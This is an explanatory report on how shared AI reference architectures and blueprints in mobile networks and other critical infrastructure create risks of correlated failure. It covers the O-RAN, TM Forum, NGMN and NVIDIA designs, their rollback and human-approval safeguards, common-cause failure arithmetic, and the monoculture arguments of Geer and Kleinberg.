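# Shared AI reference architectures in critical infrastructure and the risk of correlated failure

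## What is shared, and what it means to fail together

A reference architecture is a published design that describes a system's parts, what each does and how they connect. Engineers start from one so they don't have to design a phone network or a grid control room from scratch. A blueprint is a reference architecture that comes with working code, configurations or trained models, which a company can adapt to its own equipment. Companies that run critical infrastructure, such as mobile networks, electricity grids and payment systems, increasingly use both to add artificial intelligence (AI) to their systems.

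A shared blueprint puts the same engineering in many places. Operators get good safety practices they would not have developed themselves, but they also get any mistakes in the design, so networks that look separate to their customers may fail together. People take three broad positions on what to do about this. Some would share the blueprint widely. Others warn against a monoculture, meaning a population of systems in which most members depend on the same design, component, model or supplier. A third group would agree on common interfaces and let each operator vary what runs beneath them.

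The risk of correlated failure depends largely on what operators share, and operators that share a design have less in common than those that share a product. The vocabulary standard ISO/TS 14812:2022 defines a reference architecture as an architecture that provides "a template solution" for more specific ones, and adds that interface standards rest on such a template. LIMSWiki's *Reference architecture* describes the usual contents as a list of functions with some indication of their interfaces, and treats the implementation as a separate matter. Two companies can therefore follow the same reference architecture without sharing any code. According to *A Reference Architecture Primer* (Muller, 2020), the practical reason for having one is that it hopefully saves later projects from re-inventing and re-validating solutions. But if later teams skip a check because the original designers made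 it, an error in the original check passes to all of them.

### Mobile networks and the AI in them

The most important part of a mobile network here is the radio access network (RAN), the base stations and software that connect phones to the rest of the network. Operators traditionally bought each base station as a closed unit from one manufacturer. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body, publishes specifications that divide the base station into parts that different suppliers can make. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) explains that a radio unit, a distributed unit and a central unit together do the work of the old base station. Roughly, the radio unit sends and receives the signal, the distributed unit does the fast processing and the central unit manages connections.

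The same specifications add two controllers, which collect measurements from the base stations and send back instructions. They differ mainly in speed. According to *Understanding O-RAN* (2022), the near-real-time controller works in loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and the non-real-time controller in loops longer than 1 second. Both host applications, called xApps on the faster controller and rApps on the slower one, that adjust the radio network, often with a trained model. The slower controller also passes policies down to the faster one and, according to Gajjar and colleagues, manages model training and updates, so one new model can reach many base stations through it.

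Some of these applications advise engineers and others act alone. In a draft specification, 3GPP, the partnership that writes the main mobile standards, defines a closed control loop as a function that monitors and controls parts of the network and "operates without any intervention from a human operator", except possibly at the initial configuration. In an open loop, a person or another management system steps in. The two can share most of their steps. iTecSpec's *MDA in management loop*, a copy of 3GPP text, describes software that analyses network data and may recommend an action. A person then makes the decision in the open loop, and software makes it in the closed loop. This difference matters a good deal when a fault is shared, because an engineer who receives an absurd recommendation may refuse it. A loop that closes in 50 milliseconds leaves no time for that, so any protection has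 to come from limits that engineers set beforehand.

Operators now use AI in the radio network for at least three jobs:

- **Predicting radio conditions.** A base station must constantly choose how densely to pack data into a signal that fades and recovers as people move. Ericsson (2026) has put a neural network that predicts these changes into large-scale commercial trials on T-Mobile's live US network. The company reports close to 10% more data per unit of spectrum and download rates up to 15% higher than with the older rule-based method. The network runs inside the base station equipment, not on a controller.
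- **Steering traffic and shaping coverage.** Verizon has demonstrated applications in a live environment that move traffic and reshape the coverage of large antenna arrays, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026).
- **Finding and explaining faults.** Verizon also plans to test and deploy rApps that detect misbehaving cells and explain the root cause.

The performance figures come from the supplier, and the trials measured speed and capacity, not resistance to rare failures. But the move toward closed-loop control is clear enough. Verizon already uses it in ordinary service for a small job, with an rApp built in-house that removes manual intervention from a handover process for customers who get home broadband over the mobile network.

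### Six things that operators can share

"Using the same AI" can mean at least six different things, and each spreads a different kind of fault.

| What operators share | What they have in common | Fault that can reach them all |
|---|---|---|
| Interface standard | The format and meaning of messages between parts | A wrong value, an ambiguous rule or a missing security check in the text |
| Design | The list of parts and the connections between them | A missing safeguard, or one part on which all the others depend |
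| Reference code | A published program that each operator copies and adapts | Bugs present on the day of copying |
| Software component | A product or library that one supplier maintains | Bugs, plus any bad update after installation |
| Trained model | The same learned parameters | The same wrong output on the same unfamiliar input |
| Hosted service | One running system that every operator calls | An outage, an unannounced change of version or a loss of access |

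An interface standard is the most limited form of sharing. If the specification for a message between a controller and a base station contained a wrong limit, every supplier that followed it would build in that limit. But if a programmer at one supplier misread a correct specification, the error would affect only that company's products.

Design faults are harder to spot because they are often omissions. For example, one application might switch off a lightly loaded cell to save power while another sends phones to it. If the design has no rule for settling such conflicts, all operators that follow it have the same gap, even if their code is entirely different. A supplier can fill the gap in its own product. Aira Technologies (2026), which makes AI tools for telecoms and runs its applications on Ericsson's automation platform, lists conflict management among the platform's features.

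Reference code is a working implementation of a design. O-RAN SC's *O-RAN Architecture Overview* (2019), from the open-source project that writes software for Open RAN, describes an architecture that follows the O-RAN Alliance's. An operator that copies such code also copies its bugs, but the copies diverge as each company changes its own. This divergence is a problem because later fixes to the original do not automatically reach the copies.

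The supplier of a software component keeps control of it, so both fixes and new errors reach users quickly. TelecomTV reports that Verizon will deploy Ericsson's controller nationwide this year. The controller is part of the Ericsson platform on which AT&T, Aira and Ericsson ran an AI-generated rApp in 2025, in a test environment built to resemble AT&T's network. Two of the largest US operators are therefore working with the same supplier's platform, though the AT&T demonstration was only a test.

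Nokia, Ericsson's main European rival, has a similar spread. In July, Nokia (2026) launched a radio platform that combines its own software with computing hardware and software from NVIDIA. Pilots are due at the end of 2026 and commercial availability in 2027. In September, Nokia named eight operators that are running proofs of concept or live trials of the platform. Three of them (stc, Mobily and Zain Saudi) compete with one another in Saudi Arabia, and two more (e& and du) compete in the United Arab Emirates. The trials create no lasting dependence, but if they all led to purchases, customers in either country who switched operator to escape a fault in the platform could find the same platform at the next one.

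A trained model can be wrong without containing a faulty line of code. It may perform well on everyday radio conditions but badly on a pattern that was rare in its training data, and every copy will make the same error when that pattern occurs. The Bahraini operator Batelco is to trial the same Ericsson prediction feature that T-Mobile has been testing. If Ericsson supplies both with the same parameters, both will have the same weak spots. Ericsson points out that results from the large trials with T-Mobile matched earlier results from a few areas. This is good evidence that the feature works across varied terrain, but weak evidence about how it performs in conditions that arise once in several years.

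Unlike the rest, a hosted service has only one running copy. An operator might send network data to a cloud provider's AI and act on the answer. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google Cloud and Verizon Expand Strategic Partnership to Scale Enterprise AI* describes a partnership that includes work on network automation of this general kind. If several operators relied on one such service for decisions they could not make locally, its failure would affect them all within seconds.

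These kinds of sharing can overlap. Two operators might buy controllers from rival suppliers and still run applications built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that serves as the base for many others. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish two cases that are easy to confuse when only counting suppliers. In one, a single model becomes pervasive across critical infrastructure and its failure spreads to everything that relies on it. In the other, institutions use different models that fail together because their builders used similar data or model designs. An operator can avoid the pervasive model by buying elsewhere, but it may have no easy way to learn whether the alternative fails on the same inputs. Researchers have since measured such shared failures.

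A copied fault also needs a trigger. A bug that appears only above a certain traffic load may hit one operator in March and another in August, giving the second operator a warning and perhaps a fix. A bug is far more dangerous when operators also share the trigger, such as a calendar date, an update that goes to everyone overnight, or a national event that fills every network at once.

### Independent failures and common causes

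Two failures are independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Correlated failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent. One failure can cause another, as when a network collapses and its customers overload a neighbouring network. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail from one shared cause, such as a software fault, a bad update or a wrong value in a standard, and no system's failure has to trigger another's.

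Engineers worked on this problem long before neural networks were used in base stations. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), course notes on data centre reliability, sorts the causes into dependent ones (an interfacing system breaks), environmental ones such as heat, external ones such as earthquakes, and structural ones, where a material or design flaw affects every component of a type. A fault in a shared reference architecture is a structural cause. The notes rate structural causes "very low" for ease of both anticipation and mitigation, and add that they usually give no advance sign. These ratings are teaching judgements about hardware, not measurements, but the same reasoning applies to AI architectures, because a backup of the same design has the same flaw.

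The nuclear industry looks for such causes by grouping similar components. A report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) repeats the long-standing definition of such a group as components, usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, that have a high potential to fail from a common cause. It also warns that uncertainty in the modelling can lead analysts to overestimate the danger. Similar components are worth investigating, but their similarity alone does not establish how often they will fail together.

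A small example shows how much depends on that frequency. Suppose a country has four mobile operators, each with a 1% chance of a major AI-caused outage in a given month. These figures are illustrative.

If the failures are independent, the chance that all four operators fail in the same month is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.00000001, which is one month in 100 million. If every failure comes from a shared cause that takes down all four at once, the chance is 0.01, or one month in 100.

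Real systems would fall somewhere between. The common-cause share is the fraction of a system's failure probability that comes from causes it shares with the others. Put it at 10%. Each operator's 1% then splits into 0.1% from the shared cause and 0.9% from causes of its own. All four fail if the shared cause strikes (0.001) or if four separate failures happen to coincide (0.009 multiplied by itself four times, about 0.000000007). The total is about 0.001. In general, for *n* operators with failure probability *p* and common-cause share *β*:

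P(all fail) ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ

The formula leaves out the tiny chance that a shared and a separate failure coincide.

| Common-cause share | Chance that all four fail in a month | Average wait for such a month | Chance of at least one outage in a month | Expected operator outages per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00000001 | about 8 million years | 3.9% | 0.04 |
| 1% | about 0.0001 | about 830 years | 3.9% | 0.04 |
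| 10% | about 0.001 | about 83 years | 3.6% | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0.01 | about 8 years | 1.0% | 0.04 |

The last column is the same in every row because four operators with a 1% chance each produce an average of 0.04 outages a month, whether or not they fail together. In this example, sharing makes outages cluster, so fewer months have any outage at all. A regulator who counted outages per operator would see no difference between the rows for many years.

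The clustering matters mainly if four operators failing together do more than four times the damage of one, which is probably true for communications. When one network fails, people can borrow a neighbour's phone, businesses can fall back on a second contract and, in many countries, emergency calls can go over a rival's masts. None of these options is left when all four fail. Hacker and colleagues make it a criterion of systemic risk that the collective harm exceeds the sum of the individual harms.

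Unless the shared cause is negligible, the term *βp* is much larger than the other, and adding a fifth or tenth operator hardly reduces the chance that all of them fail together. *Common Cause Failures* gives the example of ten components that each fail with probability 0.01. The probability that all ten fail together is 10⁻²⁰ without a common cause, but about 10⁻⁴ with a common-cause factor of just 1%. The notes add the shared cause to each component's own failures, while the four-operator example splits a fixed 1%, but both show the same limit on redundancy.

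The model's crudest assumption is that a shared cause takes down every operator. A real fault might take down two of the four and leave the others running because of their settings or traffic. The chance of losing all four would then be lower than the formula gives, and the chance of losing two or three would be higher than if the operators failed independently.

The example also holds each operator's risk at 1%, but a good blueprint might lower it. Suppose four operators with independent systems adopt a common blueprint that halves each operator's risk to 0.5% but introduces a common-cause share of 10%. Expected outages fall from 0.04 a month to 0.02, while the chance that all four fail together rises from one in 100 million to about one in 2,000. If the share stayed at 10%, the blueprint would have to cut each operator's risk from one in a hundred to one in ten million to bring the chance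 of a joint failure back to its original level.

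## The case for shared blueprints

Supporters of shared blueprints argue that a common design can make networks safer as well as cheaper to run. An operator that adds AI one task at a time may end up with dozens of programs that cannot coordinate and that its engineers cannot control from one place. Tiller (2026) makes this case in *AI Native ODA*, written for TM Forum, a global alliance of telecom operators and technology companies. He writes that isolated AI projects duplicate work, limit growth and "compromise human control".

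Mobile operators have a similar worry about AI agents, which are programs that plan their own steps towards a goal and use other software to carry them out. According to NGMN Alliance's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), an August statement of operators' views, large-scale use of agents will depend less on each model's capability than on agreement across the industry. Operators need agents from different suppliers to exchange messages, prove their identity and keep auditable records. Without common ways to share information, agents in different parts of a network may work against each other because each has different information about network conditions.

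A shared design could prevent some failures caused by differences between systems. For example, one supplier's application might switch off a mobile network cell while another supplier's application is sending phones to it. The companies' own tests may not reveal this conflict, but a common rule could resolve it.

The size of telecom networks strengthens the case for shared blueprints. TM Forum's *The Essential Framework for Telecom Agentic AI* (2026), a draft from a consortium led by the South Korean operator SK Telecom, gives the example of an AI service that handles 500,000 customer sessions a day. An error rate of 0.1% would mean 500 unauthorised actions a day. The consortium concludes that operators need controls that hold whatever a model does. It also wants operators to agree on those controls, so that suppliers can build to one contract and regulators can examine one governance system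 instead of a different one for each deployment.

Equipment suppliers also favour blueprints. Dell's *Telecom Transformation Playbook* calls validated blueprints the best way for operators to modernise quickly. Dell sells equipment for such projects, so its claim is not independent evidence.

Few supporters want every operator to run the same AI. NGMN expects suppliers to keep competing on models, agents and optimisation methods after they agree on interfaces and safety mechanisms. The case for sharing is therefore strongest for parts where differences bring little benefit, such as how an agent proves its identity or records its actions.

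### What the telecom blueprints prescribe

TM Forum introduced its AI-Native Blueprint in June 2025. It covers AI agents, data, security and governance, and the day-to-day running of AI systems. TM Forum says on its project page that the blueprint should "stay at the capabilities and principle level" and not provide solutions. Despite its name, it is closer to a reference architecture than to a blueprint with working code.

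In March, TM Forum (2026) released the first three parts:

- Model as a Service (MODaaS) is a common layer through which an operator obtains and manages AI models.
- Data Products Lifecycle Management sets rules for describing data so that agents can find and use it.
- Agentic Interactions Security provides a common language for the rules that agents must follow when they deal with each other.

MODaaS is the most relevant of these to dependence on a single model. Programs send their requests to the common layer, which applies the operator's policy, routes each one to a model and tracks the cost. The model may come from a cloud company, a supplier or the operator's own staff. Kumar (2026), in *From AI promise to AI economics*, describes a single platform that runs large, small and specialised models under one set of policies. He works for Dell, which co-chairs the project. The design should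 make it easier to replace a faulty model, but every program that uses the layer depends on its policies and routing.

The Open Digital Architecture (ODA) is older and more concrete. It divides an operator's software into standard components, each with a published description of what it does and how it connects to others. A shared data model gives the components common terms, so that one supplier's "subscription" and another's "agreement" have the same meaning. Standard programming interfaces, called Open APIs, let the components exchange requests. The components run in an environment called the ODA Canvas.

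In June, TM Forum (2026) announced additions to the Canvas that manage AI agents alongside ordinary components. These additions control which data and models an agent can access and enforce limits on its behaviour. TM Forum also supplies reference code, so ODA now includes a blueprint in the strict sense.

The SK Telecom-led draft covers customer service and billing, not control of the radio network. Its design has five tiers. Customers connect through the first, and the second, a security tier, checks who is calling. The third contains the AI agents and the rules that govern them. The fourth translates approved requests for the operator's billing system, and the fifth is a human employee who takes over when the rules require it.

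The consortium's main safety feature is a data field that records the customer's consent to a purchase. The software works as follows:

1. It empties the field at the start of every turn in the conversation.
2. A single component, written as ordinary code with no AI model in it, fills the field after the customer explicitly agrees.
3. The component that carries out purchases checks the field and refuses to act if it is empty.
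4. A separate policy program makes its own check before it allows the change.

A model that misinterpreted the customer's request could still recommend the wrong purchase, but it could not complete the purchase alone. The system leaves out the purchase component for a simple balance enquiry.

NVIDIA, the chip company, provides more of the finished product. Ilan's *Calling on LLMs* announced the company's blueprint for network configuration in June 2025. The blueprint combines language models trained on telecom data with reference code, documentation and deployment tools. Developers can use it to build agents that adjust network settings and balance goals such as speed and energy use "without human input".

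NVIDIA added to this in early 2026. Dendukuri, in *NVIDIA Advances Autonomous Networks With Agentic AI Blueprints and Telco Reasoning Models*, describes four additions:

- A language model with 30 billion parameters helps engineers isolate faults, plan repairs and check changes.
- A guide written with Tech Mahindra explains how to train models on the step-by-step decisions of network engineers.
- An energy-saving blueprint tries out policies on a simulated radio network before anyone changes a live setting.
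- New tools for the configuration blueprint let several agents monitor, configure and check a network together.

NVIDIA is releasing the model, the guide and the blueprints through the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association. Operators can train the model further on their own data, which would make the copies and their errors differ somewhat.

TM Forum's designs may also come to include shared models. GSMA's *Scaling Telco AI from Ambition to Reality* reports that developers are adapting AT&T's specialised telecom models to MODaaS and the ODA Canvas for the wider industry to adopt. An operator that started with only a common interface could then find it already connected to a common model.

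NGMN's August document contains both a design and a list of unfinished work. In the design, the operator's systems check an agent's identity and permissions before it acts, and test its proposed change on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. They monitor the agent while it acts and contain it if it behaves oddly. Afterwards, they keep a full record that engineers can review. NGMN also asks for a kill-switch that shuts an agent down in an orderly way and protects the live network, because an abrupt stop could leave a change half made.

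NGMN lists twelve "potential or perceived" gaps and accepts that other organisations may already have closed some of them. Five concern how systems work together: scattered standards, the lack of a widely adopted language for agents, no agreed way to share context, incomplete data models, and no neutral layer to translate each supplier's alarms and settings. Three concern safety and control: agent identity and security, the role of human engineers, and the testing and management of agents over their lifetime. The other four are practical gaps in guidance on costs and staffing, growth to large networks, the right number of agents, and tools for people who do not write code.

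| Template | What an operator receives | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Native Blueprint | Principles and required capabilities | First three parts released in March 2026 |
| MODaaS | A standard layer for running and managing models | Certification rules still in preparation |
| Open Digital Architecture | Components, interfaces and reference code | In use, with more AI controls planned |
| SK Telecom-led framework | A detailed design for customer service and billing | Draft for review, June 2026 |
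| NVIDIA blueprints | Code, tools and a trained model | Available for operators to adapt |
| NGMN framework | A checklist of parts and twelve gaps | Published in August 2026 |

### From a written requirement to a running network

If an agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage and customers in the next street start losing calls, the network should undo the change. The blueprints all seem to require this, but the requirement can weaken at several points between the blueprint and a base station.

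Under NGMN Alliance's design, any action that might affect service should be tested in advance, authorised, traceable and reversible "where necessary". Monitoring should also trigger a rollback when an agent behaves outside its expected limits. That qualifier, "where necessary", is reasonable because some changes are harmless, but it leaves each operator or supplier to decide which changes need protection. NGMN does not offer the text as a specification and tells readers not to design products from it.

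Someone then has to turn the principle into a detailed rule. NGMN notes that TM Forum has not fully mapped its blueprint to each part of the network and leaves the solutions to suppliers. Tiller's June roadmap lists reference code for guardrails (the limits on what agents may do) as work still to do, along with a way for people to constrain, correct or terminate any agent at any point. In an announcement the same week, TM Forum described guardrail enforcement as already available. Both statements can be true if the Canvas can enforce limits but operators still have to write most of them.

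A supplier or operator then writes the software. Cassava Technologies is using NVIDIA's configuration blueprint to build a platform for African mobile networks, and has divided the work among three agents. Dendukuri explains that one monitors the network and recommends changes, another applies them and keeps the documentation, and a third assesses the effects and reverses changes that cause unintended harm. This is the clearest example of a rollback requirement becoming a working part of a telecom design. But NVIDIA's blueprints are meant to be customised, so another company could build the monitoring and configuration agents and leave the rollback agent for later.

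Two operators could install the same complete rollback agent and get very different protection, because engineers still have to choose its settings. They must decide which measurements count as harm, how bad those must become and how long the agent should watch. If the agent in the antenna example watches only the altered cell, and only for 15 minutes, it will miss lost calls in the next cell at rush hour. A change that cuts the connection to a base station is worse, because the command to reverse it cannot get through. An operator can guard against this by having the base station keep the old setting and restore it unless it receives confirmation that the new one works.

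Human approval can weaken in a similar way. The TM Forum draft led by SK Telecom includes a process for connecting new tools to AI agents. The process checks the tool's description, makes the tool searchable, sends it to a human reviewer and then begins a staged rollout, in which the tool handles a small share of traffic at first and more only if the system stays healthy. The main text presents human review as a normal stage for every tool, but in an appendix the process pauses for human approval only "where a capability is marked as requiring approval". An operator that leaves a tool unmarked can skip the review and still follow the appendix.

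The staged rollout adds further protection, but it monitors only response time, error rate and the share of requests that the policy program refuses. A tool that quickly carried out a permitted but harmful action might pass all three tests, depending on what the operator counts as an error.

The draft's consent rule is also narrower than it first appears. In a worked example, an agent can limit a family member's data use, set up an alert or buy more data. The consortium applies the consent check to the purchase because it costs money. Elsewhere, the draft requires the policy program to ask for confirmation before using any tool that changes a record, which seems to include setting the data limit, so two companies could build different safeguards from the same draft.

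An operator that borrowed this design for network control would have no customer to ask before an agent changes an antenna, so it would face the harder choice of which changes need an engineer's approval. NGMN says critical changes might need "an additional human approval or automated certification step", which allows software to take the engineer's place.

Operators have a reason to take that option. NGMN's scale from 0 to 5 describes how far a network runs itself. Most operators are at Level 2 or 3 and want to reach Level 4, where people set the policy and deal mainly with exceptions. NGMN says that human oversight of major decisions contributes to delays in fault repair at Level 3. TM Forum's security project likewise aims to apply rules at scale "without a human in the loop".

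Neither organisation recommends removing people all at once. NGMN suggests that operators first run a Level 4 system under supervision and widen its authority as they gain confidence. Daws (2026) reported in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* that, at the end of September, TM Forum urged operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions. This is sensible advice, but each operator still decides how much authority to allow.

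Blueprints are worth keeping despite their weak points. An operator working alone could forget about rollback entirely, and a shared document at least lists it. An auditor should still test the running system, because two operators that name the same blueprint may have very different safeguards.

### Government templates

Governments publish common guidance for much the same reasons, though it contains far less engineering. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security agency and partners in several other countries issued non-binding joint principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and electrical switches. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, check that a proposed use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight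 and fail-safe mechanisms.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing a critical infrastructure profile for its voluntary AI risk management framework. The framework is written for any organisation, and a profile adapts it to a particular setting. This one could help a water company and a telecom operator describe the same risk in the same terms, even if their equipment has nothing in common.

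An earlier US framework is now mainly of historical interest. The Department of Homeland Security published the voluntary framework in November 2024, dividing responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. The department wrote it with an advisory board called for by President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

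These templates share only text, so a missing safeguard could spread through them but a software bug or a faulty model could not. But every operator still has to do its own engineering, and a small utility that reads "keep human oversight" may not know how to build it. The joint principles and the 2024 framework also rest on expert judgement, and neither includes a comparison of operators that followed the advice with those that did not.

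### Adoption and evidence of benefit

Several operators have started to use or test the telecom blueprints. Their announcements show interest in the designs but contain almost no results on safety or reliability.

| Organisation | What it has done | Safety or reliability result announced |
|---|---|---|
| Telenor | Was first to integrate NVIDIA's 2025 configuration blueprint, and plans to use an extended version for its service at sea | None |
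| Cassava Technologies | Is building a platform with a rollback agent | None |
| NTT DATA | Is deploying the blueprint with a large Japanese operator to manage surges after an outage | None |
| AT&T, Globe Telecom and MTN South Africa | Backed a demonstration of MODaaS | None |
| SK Telecom and partners | Demonstrated their customer service framework | No unauthorised changes to the billing system during the demonstration |
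| Mauritius Telecom | Co-chairs work on MODaaS certification | None, as the rules are unfinished |

The MODaaS demonstration is one of TM Forum's Catalyst projects, in which members build a trial system together. TM Forum lists the three operators as the project's "champions", which does not mean that they run their networks on the system.

Some of the announcements contain impressive figures that have little to do with the blueprints. In Ilan's article, for example, Infosys claims cost reductions of up to 40% and fault repairs up to 30% faster. Those figures are for Infosys's own product, which uses other NVIDIA software, not for the configuration blueprint.

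#### Safety practice for small operators

Small operators have the most to gain from a shared blueprint because they have fewer specialists who could design safeguards from scratch. Surveys suggest that many operators need the help. According to TM Forum, 72% of telecom leaders are confident that the AI they are putting into service is trustworthy, but only 14% can produce evidence for it. TM Forum's *77% of CSPs see commercial opportunity in sovereign AI* (2026) reports that only 43% of operators already invest in the governance, audit and assurance they would need to offer AI services under national control.

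These surveys measure a problem but don't show whether a blueprint reduces it. TM Forum also has an interest in the result, since it is developing the certification that would supply the missing evidence. A better test would count how many small operators had a working rollback system before and after they adopted a blueprint, and compare them with similar operators that didn't adopt one.

Some signs suggest that safety practices can spread through shared blueprints. Cassava's rollback agent adds a safeguard to a platform intended for many different African networks. Mauritius Telecom, which serves a small island country, is helping to write the MODaaS certification rules rather than just receiving them from larger companies. But neither company has published safety results, so the only evidence of this benefit so far is the promoters' own claims.

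#### Integration work done once

The claim that shared blueprints save engineering work is better supported. An operator that wants an AI agent to use its billing software normally has to build a special connection, and the next operator has to do the same. With 40 software components and 25 operators, that means up to 1,000 connections. If each component came with a standard description that agents could read, suppliers would write 40 descriptions in total and every operator would reuse them.

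The SK Telecom-led consortium tested a version of this idea. Its draft proposes that every ODA component declare what an agent may do with it, when the agent must not use it, what data it needs and which policy applies. In the demonstration, a new tool went from this written declaration to a working service in about 48 hours. The consortium says a conventional integration takes around six months, although its table of sources gives three to six months.

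The comparison sets an observed two days against the consortium members' own estimate of months, and nobody timed two teams on the same task. The demonstration also shows how fast the process can run when everyone wants it to succeed. The consortium says AI projects usually stall later, when risk, security and compliance staff have to approve them, and a standard declaration may or may not shorten that stage.

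The second operator would probably save less than the example of 1,000 connections implies. In the draft, the consortium lists seven tools for managing a shared data plan. Only one uses a standard TM Forum interface, and it also needs a connection to the operator's system for customer balances. The other six use interfaces specific to the systems underneath. Another operator could copy all seven tool descriptions, but it would probably have to rebuild much of the software that makes the tools work.

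The evidence supports the modest claim that a common format can make connecting a tool much faster in a prepared environment. It is still unknown how much time other operators would save.

#### Many users of one design

A rare fault is easier to find when many organisations use the same software. Suppose a combination of settings and traffic causes trouble once every 1,000 months of operation. A single operator would wait about 83 years, on average, to see it. If 25 operators used the design, one of them would see it after about 40 months. This illustration assumes that the fault occurs at a different time for each operator. The others benefit only if the affected operator recognises the cause and tells them.

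This last condition is probably the hardest to meet, because operators compete and may not want to publicise their mistakes. NGMN Alliance asks them to share lessons that are not commercially sensitive. It also recommends certification and "plugfests", events where suppliers test whether their products work together. TM Forum plans a shared simulated network on which members can test new ideas. These are good proposals, but most of the work has yet to be done.

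The current trials are also few and varied. Telenor's is for ships, while NTT DATA's is for large numbers of phones reconnecting after an outage. This variety helps expose faults, provided the companies still share enough of the original code for a fault found by one to be relevant to the others. The announcements don't include how many faults the companies have found or whether they reported them to NVIDIA. The claim that wide use has made these designs more reliable is plausible, but there is no evidence for it yet.

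#### One repair for all

A shared design can also save work after someone finds a fault, because the maintainers correct it once and every user receives the correction. TM Forum says members will continuously update its AI-Native Blueprint, so they could add a missing safeguard to the shared text.

This works less well for NVIDIA's blueprints, because each operator adapts its own copy of the code and has to check that a correction still fits. A correction to TM Forum's text takes effect even more slowly, because suppliers must first change their products and operators must then install the new versions.

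Operators therefore need to know which version of a blueprint they started from and how they have changed it. They also need someone to tell them about faults. NGMN lists incident response, and the power to revoke an agent's credentials or quarantine it, among the things the industry should define. That suggests operators do not yet have a common way to withdraw a dangerous agent from many networks.

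The blueprint documents give no example of a fault that one operator found and others then repaired, so this benefit is also supported only by the promoters' claims. Past outages are a better guide to how quickly a shared repair reaches every operator.

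## The case against a single architecture

Critics took the idea of a monoculture from farming. If every farmer in a region plants the same crop, one disease can destroy the whole harvest. The security specialist Dan Geer writes in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* that Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word for computers, at a workshop in 1997.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) turned the idea into a policy argument about Microsoft Windows, which then made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States. The paper distinguishes two protections against failure, spare systems and different kinds of system. Spares protect against random faults, because two machines are unlikely to break on the same day. They do little against an attack that spreads from machine to machine, because they have the same weakness. This is the same limit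 on redundancy as in the four-operator example. Only a different kind of system helps against such an attack.

Their account also gives reason to doubt that one patch will protect everyone. When the Slammer worm spread through Windows machines, the patch for the flaw it exploited was already six months old. Microsoft was issuing a mandatory patch about every six days, and few users could keep up. Critical infrastructure companies were among those that held off on patching, because an untested change could itself cause an outage.

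Geer and colleagues wanted governments to stop any operating system from running on more than 50% of the machines in a critical industry, and to require open interfaces so that customers could switch. They gave no calculation for the 50%. Their publisher, a trade association, had spent years campaigning against Microsoft's market power, though it says they reached their conclusions independently. Their evidence was the worms that had spread through Windows, and they did not compare uniform industries with mixed ones.

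Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after the report came out. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), he felt "total vindication" when Microsoft announced code-scrambling for its next version of Windows. The technique makes copies of a program differ internally, so that an attack on one copy may not work on another. It would not correct a mistaken rule, so if a RAN controller application wrongly switches off busy cells, every scrambled copy will do the same.

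### How a better shared tool can leave everyone worse off

These early critics accepted that a common system works well on ordinary days but fails badly on rare ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can also do harm on ordinary days, even if it is more accurate than anything it replaces.

In their example, two firms each want to hire one person, and the same three people apply to both. The applicants would be worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm, but neither firm knows which is which. Each firm can rank them with its own evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

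Kleinberg and Raghavan use a standard formula for ranking errors, in which the correct order is the most likely and each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let that factor be 2 for the firms' own evaluators and 2.15 for the shared algorithm. An evaluator then puts the best applicant first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. The formula gives these average results for one firm:

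| This firm's choice | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Shared algorithm | 63.6 | 61.7 |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the other firm uses its own evaluator, this firm gains by adopting the algorithm (63.6 against 62.1).
2. If the other firm has already adopted the algorithm, this firm still gains by adopting it (61.7 against 61.5).
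3. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 61.7 each.
4. Had both kept their own evaluators, they would have got 62.1 each.

The loss comes from the best applicant being left without a job. With a shared ranking, this happens whenever the algorithm puts that person last, which is 12.9% of the time. With separate rankings, it happens only when both firms pass over that person, which is 11.6% of the time. A separate ranking gives the firms another chance to correct a mistake, but neither firm considers this benefit to the other when it chooses how to rank applicants.

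The result depends on several assumptions:

- Both firms value each applicant equally, and an applicant can take only one job.
- The firms' own evaluators make independent errors, while the algorithm gives both firms an identical list.
- When two separate rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list is on average better than the second person on it.
- The firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.
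- The shared algorithm is better than the evaluators, but only slightly.

The last assumption is very restrictive. In the example, the firms would do better by sharing the algorithm if it put the best applicant first at least about 61% of the time. The losses from sharing are also small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's cases, each of three firms gets 0.551 by sharing and would get 0.552 otherwise. In another, the loss is about 4%. Under one common model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. Under another, with 15 applicants, the second firm can do better by copying its rival's list than by using an equally accurate list of its own.

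*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later proved a limit on the damage. Firms choosing in their own interest always achieve at least half of the best possible total, however many firms and algorithms there are. If they did worse, at least one could gain by switching to the source of advice it would use in the best arrangement. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.)

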